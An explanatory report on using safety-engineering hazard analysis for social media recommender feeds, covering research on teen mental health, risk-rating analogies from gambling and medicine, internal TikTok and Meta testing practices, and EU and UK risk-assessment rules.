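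The interviewees liked the structure of both methods but saw that the methods would need adapting. For example, FMEA would have to specify who suffers the effect of a failure, and it is hard to divide a large model into separate functions. They also doubted that their employers would adopt the methods. Product teams get credit for launching things, and a product manager said that such methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it. The study provided no such evidence, because it recorded the first impressions of people with no expertise in safety engineering, and none of them carried out an analysis.

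Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, analysed two kinds of American system. One scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, and doctors and pharmacists in most states have to check the score. The other is the facial recognition software that police use to identify suspects. The team had no direct access to the systems in use, so it worked from manuals, patents, official testimony and earlier research.

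The most interesting finding is that states want the drug scores to help prevent addiction and overdoses, but the software is built to reduce "diversion", meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs. A doctor worried about looking careless may refuse to treat a patient in pain, who may then turn to something more dangerous. Similarly, engagement can be a poor proxy for what users want from a feed. Jatho and colleagues say they found the mismatch in the drug scores almost at once using STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed a lot of work to find it. But that earlier work was already published, so hindsight may have helped here too. STPA could not measure the scores' error rates, so the team had to take them from another study, which found that only 11% of the patients with the highest 1% of scores were correctly identified.

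The team listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions for facial recognition. To do so, it extended the method to cover developers' decisions, treating each one as a command that someone could fail to give. For instance, if nobody defines measures of success that include social effects, the police may trust a match too much. The team also widened the question about how long an action lasts to include doing too much or too little of something. It acknowledges that some of the problems it describes were well known, and that the results depend heavily on which experts take part. The counts do not show how many of the 32 actions have hurt anyone, or what a second team would have added.

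Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further in adapting STPA and turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They tried it on three systems:

- a statistical model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis
- a program that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes
- image generators that artists use to plan videos

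Deciding what to analyse was much of the difficulty. The researchers widened the list of losses to include losses of privacy and creativity, among others. Their diagrams covered how each system is built and used, because developers choose the data but can't directly control what a model learns from it. They also allowed a component's role to change. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctors. They also added a type of loss scenario in which retraining or a new use changes a system faster than its safeguards change, which seems especially relevant to a feed that keeps learning from its users.

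The guideline helped Rismani, Dobbe and Moon find problems that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, the sepsis model might be acceptably accurate, but a doctor who misunderstood its warnings could still make the wrong diagnosis. With the image generators, the people who built the models often had no way to give feedback to the people who had assembled the data. The lead author did each analysis and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and students later piloted the guideline. This shows that people can use the method on quite different kinds of AI, but not that they find more problems with it than with another method. The researchers recommend having several analysts compare their lists of hazards, because the results depend so much on each analyst's judgement.

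Outsiders can supply some of what a single analyst lacks. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The software applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. Eight people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations took part. The researchers judged a full STPA too complex for a workshop, so they asked participants only to add to a map of who controls what, and completed the analysis themselves.

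According to the city's public register of algorithms, officials make the final decisions and the city has assessed the software's risks. With the participants' help, the researchers worked out how those safeguards could fail. The software might use out-of-date information about a claimant, and a busy official might trust its answer and wrongly refuse benefits. The claimant could complain, but if officials deal with each complaint separately, nobody will notice that the same error keeps happening. Moderators who judge one video at a time can similarly miss a problem that recurs across many videos.

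The register said only "yes" to indicate that the risk assessments existed. When the researchers obtained one of them, they found that the city did not track error rates. When asked about errors, officials had written that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

Staff from the ombudsman's office contributed least to the map, and one said that their work was about "the human interest", whereas the map was about systems. No benefit claimants took part. The scenarios are plausible, but de Troya and colleagues did not establish whether anyone had wrongly lost benefits, or whether the city later counted its errors.

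## Do methods built for machines work on a system that acts on people?

A brake engineer can look up how tyres grip a wet road, but a feed designer has no comparable table for how a teenager will feel after 40 videos. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, examine this difference using the same control theory that underlies STPA. They treat the recommender as the controller, its recommendations as the commands and the user as the process under control. They admit that these terms fit people imperfectly and say that they are not endorsing "mind control".

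### Four conditions for control

According to Liu and Dean, a controller needs a model of the process it controls, a way to observe that process, actions that affect it, and a goal that includes safety constraints. They compare a car on autopilot with a system that recommends the next article to read.

**Goal.** The car has to reach its destination efficiently without breaking traffic laws, and engineers can express both requirements in positions and speeds. The recommender's objective, getting a click, is just as clear. But its safety constraint might be that the reader must not become more depressed, which nobody can observe directly. Liu and Dean also found few laws that engineers could turn into a specification.

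Turning a steering wheel has a known effect on a car's path, but the effect of showing someone an article is harder to establish, especially if they get information from many other places.

Physics explains most of what a car does, and engineers can design a machine so that simple equations describe it well. To model a reader, they would first have to decide what to include. What she wants to read now might be enough, or they might also need her mood and long-term goals. They would then need to know how these change, which probably varies a lot from person to person. A model without any of this information can still predict clicks well enough to make money.

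Car designers choose which sensors to fit and where, but a feed mostly records clicks and watch time. Psychologists have questionnaires about mood, but Liu and Dean consider them too imprecise for engineering. There is also no standard method for inferring someone's mood from clicks.

These difficulties matter less if the constraint applies to what the feed shows. A company can count the body-image videos in a girl's feed without knowing how she feels, but it would need to know that to choose a sensible limit.

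Safety engineers have always had to account for people as well as machines, including pilots and air traffic controllers. But pilots are trained adults who want the plane to land safely, while a feed's users include children who have no training and may not know that anything is wrong.

### Three failures

Liu and Dean use the four conditions to diagnose three failures reported in the press.

The first is Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking, which favoured posts with long comments and made content on the site angrier. They blame the model, because Facebook failed to foresee how people would respond. Long comments may have had little to do with anger while Facebook was developing the score, and the link may have grown only once the score rewarded long comments. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained of pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

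They blame a failure of observation for the violent and sexual videos that reached young children on YouTube Kids. YouTube waited for people to flag bad videos, but a small child may not realise that a video is disturbing or know how to report it, and may keep watching. YouTube later switched to creators it had approved in advance, which made it less dependent on children's reactions.

The last case is Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements, which researchers found to be skewed by race and gender. Liu and Dean blame the software's goal. US law forbids discrimination in housing and employment, but the software was set to show the advertisements to the people most likely to click.

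They call this analysis preliminary, and other diagnoses are possible. A poor model does not explain why Facebook delayed changing the ranking once it knew of the harm, so an STPA analyst would also examine the managers' goals. Still, the three diagnoses point to different repairs. Better predictions would not have helped YouTube get feedback from toddlers, and more feedback from users would not have made the advertising software comply with the law.

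### Defining harm

Engineers can begin a hazard analysis of a feed even though people disagree about what counts as harm. Parents may argue over whether a video about dieting is dangerous or merely silly, but some losses, such as a child's death or sexual exploitation, are not controversial. Legislators can also settle part of the question. As the Social Science Research Council notes, Article 34 of the DSA lists the risks that platforms must consider, including harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. A company can use that list to decide where to look, but "mental well-being" is too vague to test.

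Harm may also build up over time without any single faulty video. Nuclear plants manage a similar risk by limiting the total radiation a worker receives in a year. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, apply similar reasoning to feeds. They model users whose interest in harmful content changes with what the system recommends, and look for policies that balance clicks against harm. This shows that accumulation can be put into equations, but the equations still need suitable measurements. Radiation has a unit of dose, and nobody has found a good equivalent for feeds. Minutes of use are easy to count, but counting them equates an hour of reading messages from friends with an hour of watching videos about self-harm.

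Users also differ in how vulnerable they are. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025), a trial with 220 distressed young people, starts from the idea that many heavy users may come to no harm while distressed ones are at particular risk. Engineers often design for the people most at risk, as with child-resistant medicine bottles. A feed could instead adjust its limits to each person, but the company would then have to infer who is depressed, and it could use the same inference to hold those users' attention or sell them things. For children, one moderate limit for everyone seems safer than personal limits that depend on secretly diagnosing them.

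### Designs and creators that keep changing

A company may change its ranking every week, and nobody could repeat a five-month hazard analysis that often. But the company could keep its safety constraints fixed and automatically test every new version of the ranking against them. It would need a fresh analysis only for a larger change, such as a new kind of feed. Automatic tests would miss hazards that nobody had thought of, so the company would also have to monitor what happened after release.

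Creators are harder to deal with because they adapt to the safeguards, for instance by using coded words, whereas wind does not adapt to the design of a wing. Computer security engineers also face opponents who adapt, and they keep testing and repairing their defences for as long as a product is in use. A platform could do the same, and release a change to a small group first. But creators have little reason to adapt to a new ranking that only a few users have, so a small trial could have missed much of what went wrong with Facebook's score.

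### When the hazard makes money

A video platform may well earn more when a girl keeps watching videos that make her miserable, whereas an airline does not earn more when its planes crash. The hazard on the platform may therefore be close to what the company wants the product to do. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) quotes an internal chat in which a Meta researcher complained that orders from the top pushed everything towards "making sure people keep coming back for more".

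Haidt and Rausch cite an experiment that casts doubt on a defence platforms might offer, that people come back because they value the service. On average, American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to suppose that most other students on campus would quit too, they were on average willing to pay for everyone to leave, which suggests that many stayed because the others did.

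Moehring and colleagues want platforms to design for users' long-term satisfaction and to disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommenders. This could work where satisfied users are also profitable. Where they are not, hazard analysis can still trace the problem to a watch-time target, but the managers who would have to change that target benefit from it. By keeping it, they would also be accepting a risk on behalf of children who have no say.

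The conflict over revenue therefore calls for a response from outside the company, which courts can provide. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* notes that a jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health. If harming users costs a company money, its managers have a reason to act on the results of a hazard analysis.

### Speech and support

Limits on a feed also affect what people can say and find. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that the American lawsuits may be a way around the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A limit on repetition is milder than a ban because every video stays online and searchable. Any feed also has to leave out nearly everything. But a limit imposed by a government raises more serious free speech questions than one a company chooses.

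Some children find support online that they cannot get elsewhere, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* points out. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 52% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted, or that they had people to support them through tough times. Haidt and Rausch reply that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That may be a fair reply when judging whether a product is safe, but an engineer choosing a safeguard has to count the benefits it would remove. Analysts could list "a child loses access to support" as a loss and check whether each proposed limit would cause it.

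### Does social media harm young people's mental health?

Researchers broadly accept that children encounter bullies, sexual predators and violent videos on these platforms. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Researchers disagree about whether social media also makes young people depressed or anxious.

Haidt and Rausch make the fullest case that it does, and say openly that they are arguing for the prosecution. They rely on several kinds of evidence:

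- In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour.
- In trials that randomly assigned people to cut back, depression and anxiety tended to fall. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 such trials. The effect on depression was 0.19 standard deviations, so the average person who cut back ended up less depressed than about 58% of those who did not.
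- Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the US found that mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young women and girls.

The sceptics' best evidence is that the average link between social media use and depression is small. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, combined 153 studies that followed children over time and found a correlation of 0.09 between the two. Squaring that gives 0.008, so social media use accounts for less than 1% of the differences in depression between children. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson says that such effects may be no more than noise. Amy Orben, a Cambridge researcher, takes the findings more seriously but warns that children who are already struggling may spend more time online. Only about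 a fifth of the results in the review took account of how the children were doing at the start.

A small correlation can still involve many people. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were about 6 percentage points more common among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one. If social media caused the whole difference, there would be about 63,000 extra cases per million heavier users, with a plausible range of 27,000 to 99,000. Some of the difference may have other causes.

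Trials are better at separating cause from coincidence, but most have tested the wrong age group. Participants in Burnell and colleagues' trials were students or adults, with an average age of 23. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked 14 scholars to review the evidence. Its *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media* (2026) reports no experiments that cut social media time among healthy adolescents. According to netwars' *In search of causality* (2026), researchers announced such an experiment in January 2026, a six-week trial with 4,000 secondary school pupils in Bradford.

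The two sides also interpret the existing trials differently. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A reanalysis, *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025), grouped the studies by how long people cut back. Cutting back for less than a week made people feel worse, perhaps because they missed their apps, while longer breaks helped by about 0.16 standard deviations. A larger review of 35 trials, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, also found that longer breaks reduced depression more. Its estimate that cutting social media use worldwide could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms is much less certain, because it applies results from short trials, mostly with people of college age, to everyone.

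In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reports on four newer experiments with more than 870 young adults, whose researchers had published their plans in advance. Asking participants to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. But most broke their limits, and in the first three experiments they cut only 12 to 29 minutes from nearly three hours of daily use. The results are therefore good evidence against telling people to cut back, but weaker evidence about the effects of actually cutting back.

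Time spent may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health*, a review of long-term studies, distinguishes heavy use from "problematic" use and found no consistent harm from heavy use alone. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Addiction-like use and depression seemed to reinforce each other, particularly in girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety.

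Readers who rely on official summaries may get quite different impressions of this subject. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on it and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

Cutting back for a few weeks probably makes some young adults a little less depressed. Younger teenagers would plausibly benefit too, but the trials have not shown this.

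### Rating a risk when the evidence is disputed

A safety engineer has to assign each hazard a severity and a probability, and cannot get either from an average effect. Suppose a feed raises depression scores among 1,000 teenagers by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. Every teenager might have become very slightly sadder, or 50 might have got worse by two standard deviations while the other 950 were unaffected. A company that looks only at the average cannot tell whether it has caused a mild harm to everyone or a severe harm to one user in 20.

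The studies also measure social media as a whole, so even if Haidt and Rausch are right, a company cannot use their evidence to work out how often its feed fills up with dieting videos or how much harm that does. The company can count how often it happens from its own records, but it needs experiments to measure the harm. It can rate the risk of unwanted sexual advances with more confidence, because users can report them directly and their probability does not depend on the dispute over depression.

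How sure a company should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Haidt and Rausch ask only whether social media is more likely than not to be unsafe, because they think making children wait until 16 would do little harm. Ferguson believes that restrictive parenting and censorship could do more harm than good. A limit on repetitive videos burdens users much less than a ban, so it should need less proof. If the evidence could support either of two ratings for a hazard, a cautious team would use the worse one until it had better data.

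### Risk ratings for gambling products

Gambling regulators face a similar problem, because a slot machine that works perfectly can still harm the people who use it. Some use structured ratings of a game's features. One tool, ASTERIG, scores a game from 0 to 10 on each of ten criteria, such as how quickly a player can bet again, how long play can continue without a break, and whether the game produces near wins. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, for a maximum of 620.

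Delfabbro and Parke (2021), in *Challenges in the Measurement of Gambling Product Risk*, tried it on four typical products.

| Product | Score | ASTERIG's category |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine with fast, large bets | 522.5 | Very high risk |
| Online instant-win game | 395 | High risk |
| Scratch card | 330 | Moderate risk |
| Weekly lottery | 212.5 | Low risk |

The top and bottom of the table agree with other evidence. In Australia, New Zealand and the UK, 60 to 70% of problem gamblers name gambling machines as the main cause, and fewer than 2% name lotteries. But Delfabbro and Parke point out that most people could have guessed this without the tool. They also think the tool rates scratch cards too high, since these rarely lead to problem gambling.

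The scores also depend on whether the rater assumes a typical player or a compulsive one, which ASTERIG does not specify. Delfabbro and Parke assumed very long sessions for the online game and an hour for the scratch card. If they had assumed an hour for both, the online game would have lost 40 points and dropped from high to moderate risk. Some criteria overlap, so a fast game can score points for speed more than once. Parke helped devise a rival tool, Gamgard, and so is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check these problems from the published scores.

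Gamgard also has weaknesses. Frith, Beetham and colleagues evaluated it for New Zealand's Ministry of Health in *Gamgard Evaluation* (2021). They had two managers from the national lottery and two researchers score six games, and the scores differed, mostly by small amounts. Frith and colleagues considered the tool an adequate "preliminary screen", but knew of no proof that the boundaries between its risk categories match actual harm. Some experts they interviewed also worried that a game's safer features could offset its dangerous ones in the rating. A feed rated the same way might score better for a pop-up about taking a break, even if its videos kept playing automatically.

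Platforms could still borrow the practice of examining specific features before release. According to *Product risk*, by IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, the Dutch regulator requires a risk assessment for each type of game. A similar check on a feed might cover autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling. A total score for the app's features would be less useful because it would miss much of the risk. A slot machine follows the same rules for every player, but two children using the same app may see completely different videos.

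### Monitoring medicines after release

Medicines also affect people differently, and some of their harms are too rare or too slow to appear in trials before release. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients after a medicine is released.

Regulators look for problems that come up unusually often with one drug. A common measure is:

*reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it*

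Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, a ratio of 4. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the drug caused the damage. Many people never report side effects, news coverage can prompt a rush of reports, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble.

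Such reports work best for rare and distinctive harms, because even a few cases stand out. They are much less useful for common illnesses. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so individual reports cannot show whether a painkiller is causing more of them. Finding out requires comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised trial.

Like the heart attacks, depression in teenagers is common and has many causes, so a platform that waited for complaints would probably not learn whether its feed was adding to it. Complaints could reveal more distinctive dangers, such as a new stunt that injures children. For depression, the platform would need randomised comparisons, which it already runs to see whether changes raise engagement. DSIT suggests exploring rules that would require companies to measure mood or well-being in these tests and share the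 combined results, particularly for children. A test of a few weeks could still miss harms that develop slowly, and children's answers about their mood would need strong privacy protection.

A platform knows exactly what each user saw and when, which gives it one advantage over a drug regulator. But a feed, unlike a pill's ingredients, changes from one month to the next, so a report of harm would have to record which version of the ranking was running and what it had shown the child.

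## How do companies assess the risks of their own feeds?

Platforms usually test a change to a feed on some users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps another group on the old one, and compares them for a few days or weeks. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the change. These tests can show whether a change harms people only if the company measures harm, and somebody also needs the authority to act on the result.

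Most of what outsiders know about this testing comes from lawsuits. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares internal documents from American cases against TikTok and Meta with the risk reports that both companies publish in Europe. The documents need to be read with care because most became public through the plaintiffs' filings and expert witnesses, some are undated or several years old, and the companies have not yet had a full chance to answer them in court. When journalists reported on similar material in 2024, a TikTok spokesman said it "cherry-picks misleading quotes", according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024).

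### Metrics that can block a launch

A team that runs an A/B test usually has a target it hopes to improve and some "guardrail" metrics that the change must not make worse. One of TikTok's guardrails protected the time users spent on the app, rather than the users themselves. According to a complaint by the state of Kentucky, TikTok's head of research and development would accept screen-time tools for minors and "excessive users" if the tools cut their time on the app by no more than 5%.

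TikTok's rule would have rejected any tool that reduced use by more than 5%. Chapman and Steinberg calculate that for the heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds, who spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, a 5% cut from 242 minutes would leave 230. In TikTok's test, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. An employee had pointed out that these users see advertisements, so the tools could cost the company revenue. A safety engineer would have set a minimum reduction instead and rejected any tool that did not achieve it.

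Meta's guardrails included safety. The plaintiffs cite a technical document under which a change in ranking could worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for the general population. The limit may have been looser for teenagers because they are a smaller group, so their figures vary more by chance and a very tight limit might block harmless changes. But according to another internal document, teenagers were already more than twice as likely as the average user to come across bullying, self-harm and violence.

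The small drop in safety that Meta allows for each change can also add up. If Meta launched 50 changes and each used its full allowance, safety would end up about 13% worse for teenagers and 5% worse for everyone else. A company that limits the drop from each change therefore also needs to limit the total.

Companies can also predict fairly accurately when a safeguard will do very little. Before Instagram launched a reminder to take a break, Meta forecast that 99% of teenagers would not switch it on and that it would have no real effect on time spent or revenue. Only 0.4% switched it on. TikTok's figures show how much defaults matter. Between 77 and 91% of its users had the daily time-limit reminder, which TikTok turned on by default, while about 1.5% used the screen-time breaks, which they had to find and turn on themselves. Users who had the time-limit reminder may still have dismissed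 it every day.

### A safeguard withheld from one user in ten

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to recommend fewer clusters of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. It left about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, on the old version as a control group. Bloomberg revealed this in August 2026, citing a confidential TikTok document. The Law Society of Ireland's *US senators slam TikTok's 'depraved' experiment* quotes the company's explanation that it had to strike "a delicate balance" between safety and measuring how the change affected the number of daily users.

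Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, entered the control group in January 2022 and died by suicide the following month. In a US Senate (2026) letter demanding an explanation, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal describe TikTok's own review of the 7,563 videos he watched in his last two weeks. TikTok found themes such as sadness or personal struggles in 73% of them, and nearly 10% broke its rules. Nobody can tell from one case whether the safeguard would have saved him, but the review shows how concentrated a feed could become without it.

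Having a control group was not wrong in itself, since TikTok could not have learned much about its safeguard without one. The senators accept that companies commonly test whether a measure works. Medical researchers also withhold new treatments from some patients, but they ask for consent, have independent experts watch the results, and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

The control group was also much larger than a test of safety seems to require. If 10% of users had heavily concentrated feeds, about 14,000 users in each group would have been enough to detect whether the safeguard reduced that to 9%. A group of 15 million is useful for detecting tiny changes in how many people open the app each day. TikTok could have used a far smaller group and left children out of it. The Next Web reports that the company says it is committed to user safety.

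### Who can say no

Large platforms also have staff who review planned changes. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that took effect in 2020, Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product. It also runs "integrity" reviews, which cover problems such as violent content and false information. For years, product teams generally needed the reviewers' approval before launching.

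In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that it needed fewer people because more reviews were automated.

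Automated review could be better in some ways, since software applies the same checks to every change and does not get tired. But a questionnaire covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and the team that wants to launch the change answers it. Meta could estimate how much the system misses by having human reviewers check a random sample of the changes it approved and counting how many they would have stopped.

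Facebook took about three years to heed a warning about its feed. Users can react to a post with an angry face, and the ranking formula once gave that reaction several times the weight of a like. A Meta employee quoted by Chapman and Steinberg complained that Mark Zuckerberg had described the angry face as a way to show dislike, yet the feed showed users more of what they had reacted to that way. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active as before, which made the warning an easy one to act on.

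Zuckerberg overrode another warning, about camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Instagram had temporarily banned these filters in 2019. According to a complaint by the attorney general of Massachusetts, a Meta vice-president, Margaret Stewart, proposed a permanent ban and other senior staff supported it. In April 2020 Zuckerberg rejected the proposal, saying that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they did harm. A safety engineer would more likely have asked for evidence that the filters were safe for 13-year-olds. The filters are not part of the feed's ranking, but the case shows that many people at Meta can object to a feature and that the chief executive can overrule them all.

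### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA turns risk assessment into a legal duty for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 34, each of them must assess four groups of "systemic risks" at least once a year:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
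- harm to public health, to minors, and to people's physical and mental well-being

The platform must consider how its recommender system affects these risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigations, which may include changing the recommender. The European Commission enforces both articles and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The DSA also requires each company to have a compliance department that is independent of the people who run the service and reports directly to the board, but it does not give that department a veto over launches.

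The law firm Slaughter and May says the scheme relies on "self-incrimination", because a company has to explain how its product is bad for people while making money from their engagement. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Click, Branch, Audit* that the law does not settle how to assess risks to fundamental rights or which indicators to use. Companies have therefore invented their own systems, so a "medium" risk rating from one company cannot be compared with the same rating from another. In 2025 TikTok sorted its risks into four categories, while Meta used eight risk areas and 22 "problem areas" that follow the way its teams are organised.

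Article 34 also requires a platform to assess the risks before it introduces anything likely to have a "critical impact" on them, because an annual report would come too late for a dangerous new feature. The first test of this rule was TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have made before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, which it feared would be addictive, particularly for children. TikTok suspended them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

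The rule worked quickly in that case, probably because the rewards were new, easy to see and easy to remove. Changing the weights in a ranking formula might affect children more, but outsiders would not notice the change. The Commission accepted TikTok's commitment instead of ruling on whether the company had broken the law, so the case did not settle how big a ranking change has to be before it counts as critical.

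### The UK's children's risk assessment

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes a narrower duty that is in some ways closer to hazard analysis. Services that children are likely to use had to complete a children's risk assessment by July 2025, following guidance from Ofcom. They must rate the risk separately for each kind of harmful content, including pornography, bullying and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must consider children in different age groups, and features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay. They must also do a new assessment before significantly changing the service's design or operation. This threshold seems lower than the DSA's "critical impact".

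A company that follows these rules must rate self-harm content and dangerous stunts separately. But because the assessment starts from types of content, the company may overlook videos that are harmless individually but harmful in bulk. Ofcom added two types to the list, content that shames people for their bodies and content that promotes depression and hopelessness, but a cheerful video called "What I eat in a day" fits neither. The public also sees less of the results than under the DSA, which requires platforms to publish reports, because the British law requires only certain large services to publish a summary.

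### TikTok's assessment of "Concentrated Content"

TikTok's 2025 report for the EU covers almost the same hazard as the invented example of the 14-year-old girl and the body-image videos. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines the report closely. TikTok calls repeated videos on one theme "Concentrated Content". It acknowledges that recommendations based on a user's interests may narrow what that person sees, and that repetition may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules.

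The report does not rate this risk by itself. It gives one set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", which also include extended use, comparing oneself with others, and dangerous challenges:

- **Severity:** medium-high
- **Probability:** likely
- **Inherent risk** (before mitigations): medium-high
- **Residual risk** (after mitigations): medium

A reader cannot tell which of these dangers TikTok thinks is worst, or whether the mitigations reduced all of them. The ratings also combine children with adults, although the text covers the two groups separately.

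TikTok's main mitigation is *dispersion*, in which software spaces out videos on themes that could become a problem if someone watched many of them in a row. These themes include borderline extreme dieting and stories about mental health. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

To support the residual rating, TikTok reports that between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 it removed, after user complaints, 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous activities policy. As Isola points out, these numbers cannot measure whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove. TikTok could remove twice as many rule-breaking videos without reducing the number of permitted dieting videos in a girl's feed.

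TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out certain words or hashtags. That must be less than 6% of its EU users, because TikTok is subject to the DSA's strictest duties, which apply only to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The figure does not show whether the filters changed what those people saw.

An analysis like the one of the 14-year-old's feed would have recorded rather different things.

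| Question | TikTok's 2025 report | A hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What is the hazard? | Repeated exposure to Concentrated Content, within a wider category | The feed of a user under 18 is concentrated on body image |
| How could it arise? | Recommendations follow interests and past engagement | Specific scenarios, such as the ranking model counting a distressed pause as interest |
| How much repetition is too much? | Not disclosed | A stated limit, such as 3 videos in any 20 |
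| What is the evidence that the safeguard works? | Videos removed and filters in use | How often feeds exceed the limit, with and without the safeguard |
| What would lead to a change? | The "latest information" | Any breach of the limit |

The comparison is a little unfair, because TikTok may have a more detailed analysis that it does not publish. It also has a reason to keep the exact limit secret, since creators might try to get round it. But it could publish how often feeds exceed the limit without revealing the limit itself, and show it to the Commission in confidence.

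TikTok has also shown that it can collect the evidence in the fourth row. In an American experiment, it compared users with and without its early safeguard against repetition. The results are too old to support a rating for 2025 and come from outside Europe, but TikTok could run a smaller, more careful version there.

### What the European Commission found

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about how TikTok and Meta had assessed and reduced these risks. In July it issued a separate finding about the safety of minors' accounts on TikTok.

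| Finding | Missing from the assessment | Mitigations judged weak | Changes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design (February) | Minors' use at night; how often people open the app | Screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss; parental controls that take time and skill | Disable infinite scroll over time; add effective breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design (July) | Effects of autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations; minors' use at night | Similar tools and parental controls; a separate page of safety tips | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; base the recommender less on engagement |
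| TikTok, rabbit holes (November) | How the recommender may lead people into rabbit holes | Dispersion; refreshing the feed; the "not interested" button | Give more weight to stated preferences; stop relying on viewing time; make controls easier to reach |

In its preliminary findings on addictive design, the European Commission criticises TikTok and Meta for ignoring data they already had. It says that TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The court documents show that TikTok had studied this. In one internal analysis, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The Commission says that Meta also disregarded information about minors' use at night (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).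 Meta had a similar analysis, in which a third of teenagers' Instagram sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification.

Safety engineers would rank the Commission's proposals above the reminders it criticises, because switching off autoplay removes part of the hazard. The Commission's announcements do not report a trial of these changes, so they do not establish whether the changes would make children healthier.

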